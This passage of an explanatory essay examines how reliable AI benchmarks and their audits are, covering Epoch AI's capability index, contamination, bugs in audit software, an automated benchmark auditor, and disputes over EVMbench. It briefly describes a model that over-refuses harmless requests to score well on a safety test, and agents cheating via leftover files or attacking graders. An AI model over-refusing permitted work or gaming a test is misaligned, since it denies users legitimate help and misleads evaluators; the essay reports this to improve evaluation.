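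Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports every other rating with a 90% interval. It also compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models near that difficulty. By the same formula, a model that improved from 165 to 170 would go from 83% to 88% on WeirdML and from 98% to 99% on ARC-AGI, so WeirdML would stay informative for longer.

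### What a single ability hides

The ECI assumes that one number can describe a model. As an approximation this is surprisingly good. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. (Its account of the analysis gives these two figures in the opposite order in one place.)

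Epoch AI acknowledges that much of the agreement comes from the wide range of models. Results on METR's tasks run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Buyers usually want to compare models released within a few months of each other, and a high correlation across six years of models doesn't help much with that.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains after removing the shared ability. One component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The next was only borderline significant, but models at one end of it were good at working as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. The same pattern appears in individual predictions. Ho and colleagues found that their formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on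 SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a test of identifying where photographs were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

The residual may matter more than the rating to a company that wants a coding agent. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field.

Nobody has settled how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one of which found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while the other found a single one. A single strong factor could reflect one general ability that improves everything. It could also arise because developers work separately on every skill that customers and benchmarks demand, so that scores rise together without one skill helping another. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern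 weak evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a high index is a less reliable guide to how a model will do on a task that no developer has trained for.

The index also uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions, so it can't identify a broken question. A benchmark split into two halves and entered as two benchmarks would count twice.

### Predicting results outside the test

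A model's score on an informative test should help predict how the model does on something else. Ho and colleagues checked this using METR's time horizons. They fitted a line relating estimated ability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then tested its predictions on the rest.

| Used to predict the time horizon | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Combined ability from all 38 benchmarks | 0.85 |
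| GPQA Diamond alone | 0.75 |
| Median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified alone | below 0 |

A negative figure means the predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. This is a poor result for SWE-bench Verified, because most of METR's tasks also involve software. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had taken both tests, and a sample that small can easily produce a high figure by luck.

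Combining benchmarks clearly helps, but 0.85 probably overstates how well the index would predict anything a user cares about. Time horizons and benchmark scores have both risen steadily, so a model's release date alone would presumably predict its time horizon fairly well. METR's measure, like the benchmarks, also uses tasks that a program can grade. If such tasks have something in common that ordinary work lacks, the two measures will agree even though both are misleading about ordinary work.

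That caution applies to changes in the trend too. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, and noted that METR's data suggest a similar acceleration. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with a constant rate of progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time. They recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation.

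Evidence about real outcomes is much scarcer. For coding, METR's experiments found that software maintainers would have rejected much of the code that passed the older tests. For cybersecurity, The Next Web quotes David Slater, whose company Armadin uses AI agents to attack its clients' systems. He said that his agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks, and that the field was "very far away from measuring" whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater isn't neutral, because he sells a more realistic kind of testing, but regulators would need the measurement he says is missing.

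The indicators have different blind spots:

| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom, the distance from the best score to 100% | Saturation | Tasks that nobody can pass, which look like room for improvement |
| Separation of the top models | Saturation, or too few tasks | Contamination, or a test of the wrong ability |
| Stable rankings across tests | Quirks of one test | Faults that all the tests share |
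| The gap between old and fresh questions | Contamination and overfitting | Faults that the fresh questions inherit |
| Prediction of results elsewhere | A test of the wrong ability | Faults in the other measure, or a trend that both follow |

### A leaked test with excellent statistics

Five models can each solve 60% of school arithmetic problems, but each trained on a different amount of web text containing the answers to a 500-question test. Each model correctly answers every question it memorised and 60% of the rest.

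| | Share of answers memorised | Score on the test | Score on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 25% | 70% | 60% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Model 4 | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| Model 5 | 90% | 96% | 60% |

The five models are equally good at arithmetic, yet the test looks excellent statistically. Neighbouring models are six to ten points apart, well beyond the standard error, and Akhtar and colleagues' index would be almost zero, their lowest category of saturation. Models that pass one question tend to pass the others, so very few questions would look suspicious. An item response model would also fit well, but its ability scale would measure how much each model had memorised, and a question's difficulty would depend on how rarely its answer appears on the web.

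New questions expose this fault immediately, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong ability. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a safety test containing only harmful requests, on which a model can do well by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. One model might refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests and 60 of 100 harmless ones, while another refuses 85 of the harmful requests and 2 of the harmless ones. The first would score higher on this test and on any new set of harmful requests, and the difference would be reliable and easy to measure. Many people would still prefer the second model. A critic can show why by adding harmless requests and counting refusals of those as errors, but the original table of answers gives no reason to add them because it covers only harmful requests.

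## Checking the critics: audits that were themselves audited

A critic's verdict on a benchmark is also a measurement, and a bug in the critic's software can invalidate it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report that this happened to them repeatedly while checking five safety benchmarks.

They were running a perturbation audit, in which researchers alter the questions and check whether the score changes. Relabelling the options of a multiple-choice question from A, B and C to 1, 2 and 3 shouldn't matter, but changing the question's meaning usually should. For example, if the bakery problem asked how many rolls were sold instead of how many remain, the answer would change from 36 to 108.

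Li and colleagues took 200 questions from each benchmark and tested two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which gave ten results. They altered each question's format, its wording and its meaning, and then calculated

ratio = M / max(F, W, 0.01)

where M, F and W are the average changes in score after altering the meaning, format and wording. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the score depends more on what a question means than on how it looks. The 0.01 keeps the ratio finite if format and wording make no difference at all.

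### Five failures in one audit

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and on BBQ, some of the alterations never reached the model. The program stored the new option labels where the scorer didn't read them, so the model got the original question every time. An earlier check had found only 0.2% and 1.8% of the questions unchanged, because it looked at a different part of the program. Anyone reading the results would have concluded from the unchanged scores that formatting had no effect.

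An older version of the software let models answer freely and searched the text for their choice. On TruthfulQA, it could read only 44% of Qwen's answers and counted the other 56% as wrong. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and the software can read 44% of its answers and is equally likely to read right and wrong ones. The model would score 31%. If a new layout made 60% of the answers readable, the score would rise to 42%, although the model had not improved.

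Scoring rules went wrong in several places. CrowS-Pairs pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, and the program counted the more stereotyped sentence as correct, which made Mistral appear 99% fair. On TruthfulQA, the software listed the correct answers first, which favours a model that tends to pick the first option. Qwen got a perfect score in an early run.

The worst scoring fault affected ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is toxic. The scorer was meant to compare the probabilities of two possible replies, but it used only the 50 most likely next tokens, and usually neither reply was among them. It then defaulted to the more common label. Altering the format or wording therefore didn't change the score, while altering the meaning changed it by 0.2 only because the correct answers had changed. The formula would give a ratio of 0.2/0.01 =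 20, which would count as excellent even though the scores mostly didn't depend on the model's output. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while fixing the labelling fault, and noticed it only when they looked at the raw probabilities.

The margins of error were unreliable too. To estimate them, the program repeatedly drew random samples of questions. It drew the original questions and their altered copies separately instead of keeping each question with its copies, so the difference between the two also reflected which questions it happened to draw. For a Llama model that the researchers later dropped, this gave a ratio of about 9.5 with an interval 26.4 wide. They have no like-for-like comparison to show how much of that width came from the mistake.

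Even a correct calculation could be impossible to interpret. Replacing the people in a BBQ question with people from another group shouldn't change a fair model's answer. Qwen's score didn't change at all, so its ratio was 0. This might mean that the model was fair or that the benchmark was insensitive. Qwen scored only 34% on questions with three options, so it may have been guessing.

### Ten results, none confirmed

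Li and colleagues turned these failures into six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it:

| Check | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Fewer than 20% of alterations fail to reach the scorer, and it can read at least 95% of free-form answers | Partly implemented |
| G2 | The model clearly beats guessing on the original questions | Implemented |
| G3 | Altering format or wording moves the score by at least 0.02, so that the ratio isn't a division by almost nothing | Implemented |
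| G4 | The margins of error keep each question with its altered copies | Implemented |
| G5 | The audit states whether a good model's answers should change | Proposed |
| G6 | After every repair, someone inspects the scorer's output and adds a test that fails on the old bug | Proposed |

Three of the ten results were ineligible because the method didn't suit the benchmark. Three others used unvalidated scorers, and two failed G2, one of which also failed G3. The two TruthfulQA results passed every check in force, with ratios of 13.0 and 8.3, but the researchers still classed them as exploratory. No result could have been confirmed because the researchers had only proposed G5 and G6, so having zero confirmed results out of ten is not evidence for or against the five benchmarks.

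Confirmation would also have shown less than it suggests, because the ratio ignores direction. A score that moves the wrong way when the meaning changes counts as much as one that moves the right way. The researchers planned a human check of the direction but dropped it. To their credit, they gave the measure a more modest name, changing "Construct Sensitivity Ratio" to "Contrast Selectivity Ratio".

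The same three people wrote the code, found its faults and designed the checks, and they could report only the faults they noticed. Their study shows that a broken audit can produce plausible numbers, but not how often this happens.

### One program audits 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, a program that audits benchmarks on a much larger scale. (BenchJack's first author is also called Wang, but the two groups are separate.) One AI agent downloads a benchmark and collects each task's description, environment, tests and answer. A second agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, checks these for faults.

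The second agent rates each fault by whether five experienced developers could work out what the tests require if they received the task without its tests. The fault is major if no amount of expertise would be enough, and minor if they could do it with some effort. A task that is clear but very difficult has no fault. An audit costs about $0.60 per task, so checking a 500-task benchmark usually costs a few hundred dollars.

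The program found major faults in 8,819 of 34,285 tasks, or 25.7%, and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share with major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety.

To measure precision, the researchers reviewed 56 of the reported major faults themselves. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Because the sample is small, the 73% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The sample also came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them in the safety or medical groups, which had the highest rates of reported faults. In those groups the program sometimes flagged nearly every task, including 195 of 200 in ClinBench and 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. One fault may run through a whole benchmark, or the program may have misinterpreted the benchmark's purpose. Somebody should check a few of these by hand before anyone quotes the 42.2%.

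Outside evidence gives the program some support. Without searching the web, it flagged the Pyreverse and SymPy tasks that OpenAI had used as examples when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified. But Opus 4.7 came out almost two months after OpenAI's post, so its training data may have included discussion of those tasks.

### How much did the program miss?

Precision doesn't account for faults the program missed. To measure recall, an auditor needs a list of real faults from another source. Wang and colleagues had three such lists, all short. One came from the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, who had independently fixed faults in their own benchmark. The other two covered scientific benchmarks and came from the makers of BenchGuard, another auditing program.

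| Benchmark | Known faults | Found exactly | Found at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 | 14 | 17 |
| BixBench | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 57 | 39 (68%) | 47 (82%) |

One of the faults it missed was in a Terminal-Bench task about repairing a code repository, where files left over from the installation let an agent cheat.

The 68% probably doesn't apply to the audit of 168 benchmarks. These tests used an older model, Opus 4.6, and on Terminal-Bench 2 the program could also read logs of agents attempting the tasks. In the larger audit it read only the task materials. When the researchers compared the two methods on the same benchmarks, reading the materials alone caught an average of 53% of the major faults reported with logs. They considered this a sign that the simpler method is robust, but the method behind the 25.7% still missed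 nearly half of those faults on average.

The paper doesn't compare its results with OpenAI's audits, but doing so suggests that the program's recall may be even lower on coding tasks. The program found major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's engineers found 82 flawed tasks among the 138 they examined. Even if all 21 were among those 82, the program caught only about a quarter of them. On SWE-bench Pro, it found major faults in 85 tasks. OpenAI's two reviews counted 200 and 249 broken tasks, so the program's recall was at most 43% by the first count and 34% by the second. Some of the difference may come from how the audits judged severity, because the program found minor faults in another 36 tasks in Verified and 142 in Pro. OpenAI's reviewers could also have flagged too many tasks.

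False alarms make the reported share of faulty tasks too high, and missed faults make it too low. A rough correction is

true share = reported share × precision / recall

The 25.7% is the share that one program flagged, and the true share could be considerably higher or somewhat lower. If the program had a precision of 73% and a recall of 68%, the true share would be 25.7% × 0.73 / 0.68, or about 28%. With the same precision and a recall of 40%, it would be 47%.

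These errors matter because removing flagged tasks can change a leaderboard. When the researchers excluded every SWE-bench Verified task that the method with logs had flagged, a coding agent called Warp rose from 11th to fourth. Average scores also rose, but removing any set of difficult tasks would raise them, whether or not the tasks were broken. Wang and colleagues checked whether the program was simply flagging tasks that agents had failed, and found that it also flagged many that agents had passed. A stricter test would remove equally difficult tasks that the program had not flagged and compare the results.

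### Agreement between two auditors

When there is no list of known faults, a second auditor can at least show whether the verdicts are consistent. Suppose two auditors examine the same 100 tasks and each flags 30, with 20 tasks flagged by both.

| | Second auditor flags it | Second auditor doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First auditor flags it | 20 | 10 |
| First auditor doesn't | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 tasks, which sounds good. But if each had flagged 30 tasks at random, they would still have agreed on about 58, since 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

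κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

When faults are rare, raw agreement is even more misleading. If two auditors each flag five tasks out of 100 and only two of those tasks are the same, they agree on 94% of the tasks, but kappa is only 0.37. OpenAI's two reviews of the same 286 tasks in SWE-bench Pro can't have a kappa above about 0.51, because one review flagged 200 tasks as broken and the other flagged 249.

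Consistent auditors can still be wrong. If two copies of the same program flag the same 30 tasks as broken, and all 30 are sound, their kappa is 1 and their precision is zero. A low kappa is more informative, because when two auditors disagree about a task, one of them must be wrong, unless the definition of a broken task is too vague to decide.

### Estimating faults that nobody found

The overlap between two auditors' findings can also help estimate how many faults both missed. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and see what share of a second catch has marks.

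Suppose one auditor finds 40 real faults and another finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults. If that auditor also found half of all the faults, there must be 60, because

total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about ten remain.

This works only if a fault that one auditor misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Auditors often miss the same kinds of faults. Imagine a benchmark with 100 faults, 40 of which appear only when someone runs the tests. Both auditors read the code without running it, so they can find only the other 60. Among those, one finds 40 and the other 30, with 20 in common. The estimated total is still 60, which suggests that 10 faults remain unfound when the real number is 50.

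False alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If each auditor also reports five faults that don't exist, and these don't overlap, the estimate rises to 45 × 35 / 20, or about 79. Someone therefore has to confirm the reported faults before doing the calculation.

The figures for Terminal-Bench 2 give a rough real example. The maintainers fixed 21 faults, of which Auto Benchmark Audit found 14. It also found eight others, in tasks the maintainers hadn't changed, that Wang and colleagues confirmed by hand, which brought its total to 22. The estimated total is 21 × 22 / 14 = 33 faults. The maintainers and the program found 29 between them, which would leave about four undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because conspicuous faults are easy for both to find, which makes the overlap larger than it would be if their strengths were entirely different.

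Planting faults tests recall more directly. An organiser could plant 20 faults (wrong answers or missing requirements) in sound tasks without telling the auditor where they are. If the auditor finds 15, its estimated recall on such faults is 75%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The auditor should also receive some unaltered tasks, so that flagging everything doesn't look like success.

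The main limitation, as Li and colleagues point out, is that whoever plants the faults must already know what kinds to plant. Nobody would have thought to plant the ToxiGen bug before seeing something like it. Artificial faults may also be too easy to spot. Changing the bakery answer from 36 to 37 would hardly fool anyone who does the sum. Real mistakes from the past might make a better test. Epoch AI could give an auditor the original versions of the 135 FrontierMath problems it corrected, mixed with problems that didn't need correcting. Those errors got past expert reviewers, although the set would still leave out errors nobody has found yet.

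### Two critiques of EVMbench

Critics can also make their work easy for others to check. EVMbench tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. OpenAI released it on 18 February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It contained 120 flaws from 40 security audits.

Less than two weeks later OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reported that at least four of the flaws marked as high severity were invalid because the described attacks don't work. One attack was supposed to obtain two refunds by cancelling the same order twice. But the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and an order without an owner can't be cancelled. Another attack required a subtraction to go below zero and wrap around to an enormous number. Older versions of Solidity, the contract's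 language, allowed this, but the version the contract uses stops with an error.

OpenZeppelin named the contract and gave a reason for each of the four, so any Solidity programmer can check its claims without trusting the company. That matters because OpenZeppelin sells security audits and said in the same post that it was working on its own AI security tools.

OpenZeppelin's wider conclusions are less certain. Four flaws are 3.3% of the original 120, so they could change an agent's detection rate by at most about three percentage points. That might reverse the order of two close rivals, but OpenZeppelin's claim that it would "meaningfully reshape any tool's score" seems too strong. The company also didn't report how many entries it had reviewed, so readers can't calculate an error rate. All four flaws came from contracts for one blockchain, Tempo. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes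 the Tempo material as an addition to the audit competitions that supplied most of the benchmark. The flaws are therefore weak evidence against the competition entries, although OpenZeppelin specifically warned about relying on those.

OpenZeppelin also suggested that the benchmark might be contaminated, since models may have read the public audit reports in training. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) investigated this in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* by testing agents on 22 real attacks that took place after the models' release. On EVMbench, the best agent at launch had exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. On the new attacks, all 110 exploit attempts by five agents failed, although the best agent detected 65% of the flaws. Peng and colleagues concluded that exploitation is harder than EVMbench suggests.

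But they also changed the task. Their agents had to read the state of a copy of the real blockchain, prepare the necessary tokens and make a profit, all without hints. They acknowledge that this is stricter than EVMbench. The zero therefore doesn't show how much of the 72.2% came from memorisation. The detection results don't point to memorisation either, because the best rate in the same study was higher on the new attacks (65%) than on the old flaws (47.5%), though each new task had only one flaw to find. Contamination remains plausible, but this study can't separate it from the change in difficulty.

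Peng and colleagues checked their own grader by comparing the verdicts of three judge models on whether an agent had detected a flaw, and found an accuracy of 99.2%. They also published their scripts and data. One of the three researchers works at the security firm BlockSec and another was an intern there, so they have a commercial interest similar to OpenZeppelin's.

### Replies and corrections

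By July 2026, OpenAI had changed its EVMbench announcement to report 117 flaws and a best exploitation score of 71.0%, down from 72.2%. The page was still dated 18 February and didn't mention the change, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI accepted any of OpenZeppelin's objections, found errors itself or changed the numbers for some other reason.

OpenZeppelin had asked for a defined process for disputing entries. With such a process, maintainers can explain why a supposed error is correct, as LMArena did when it answered some criticisms of Chatbot Arena, and critics can show that they raised an objection even if nobody answers, as apparently happened with the commenter who reported faults in SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI handled corrections better when it gave the revised FrontierMath a version number and a date, and published how many problems it had corrected or removed.

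A verdict on each task is more useful to maintainers than a percentage. Wang and colleagues released all their program's findings, each with a location in the benchmark's files, a reason and a suggested repair, so a maintainer who disagrees with one can check the file in question. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken is harder to dispute without a list of the broken tasks. Reviewers should also record their own verdicts before they see the machine's, as OpenAI asked its engineers to do, because a confident explanation of a supposed fault can make a sound task look doubtful.

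Li and colleagues also want auditors to publish a log of their own mistakes. Each entry would state the fault, when and how it was found, which results it affected, and what a reader would have seen in the published numbers. It would also say whether the fault was there from the start or came from a repair, and give the fix, a test for the fix, how far the main result moved, and anything still unfixed. The ToxiGen bug shows why the log should include repairs, since a reader who saw only the final numbers couldn't know that an earlier repair had made the audit worse.

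This matters to regulators too. According to Li and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act, the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and a Chinese national standard all call for documented evidence from evaluations, but none requires a particular benchmark. An audit may become part of that evidence, and regulators are unlikely to rerun its code.

Critics also need to report each other's findings correctly. In the BenchJack paper, Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI found flawed tests in over half of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, and that these tests "could pass with incorrect solutions". OpenAI had mainly reported the opposite problem. In 75 of the 82 flawed tasks, the tests could reject correct solutions.

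The mistake doesn't affect BenchJack's own attacks, which ran on the real graders. But a maintainer who relied on the paper's summary of OpenAI's audit might make the tests stricter, even though most of the faults came from tests that were already too strict.
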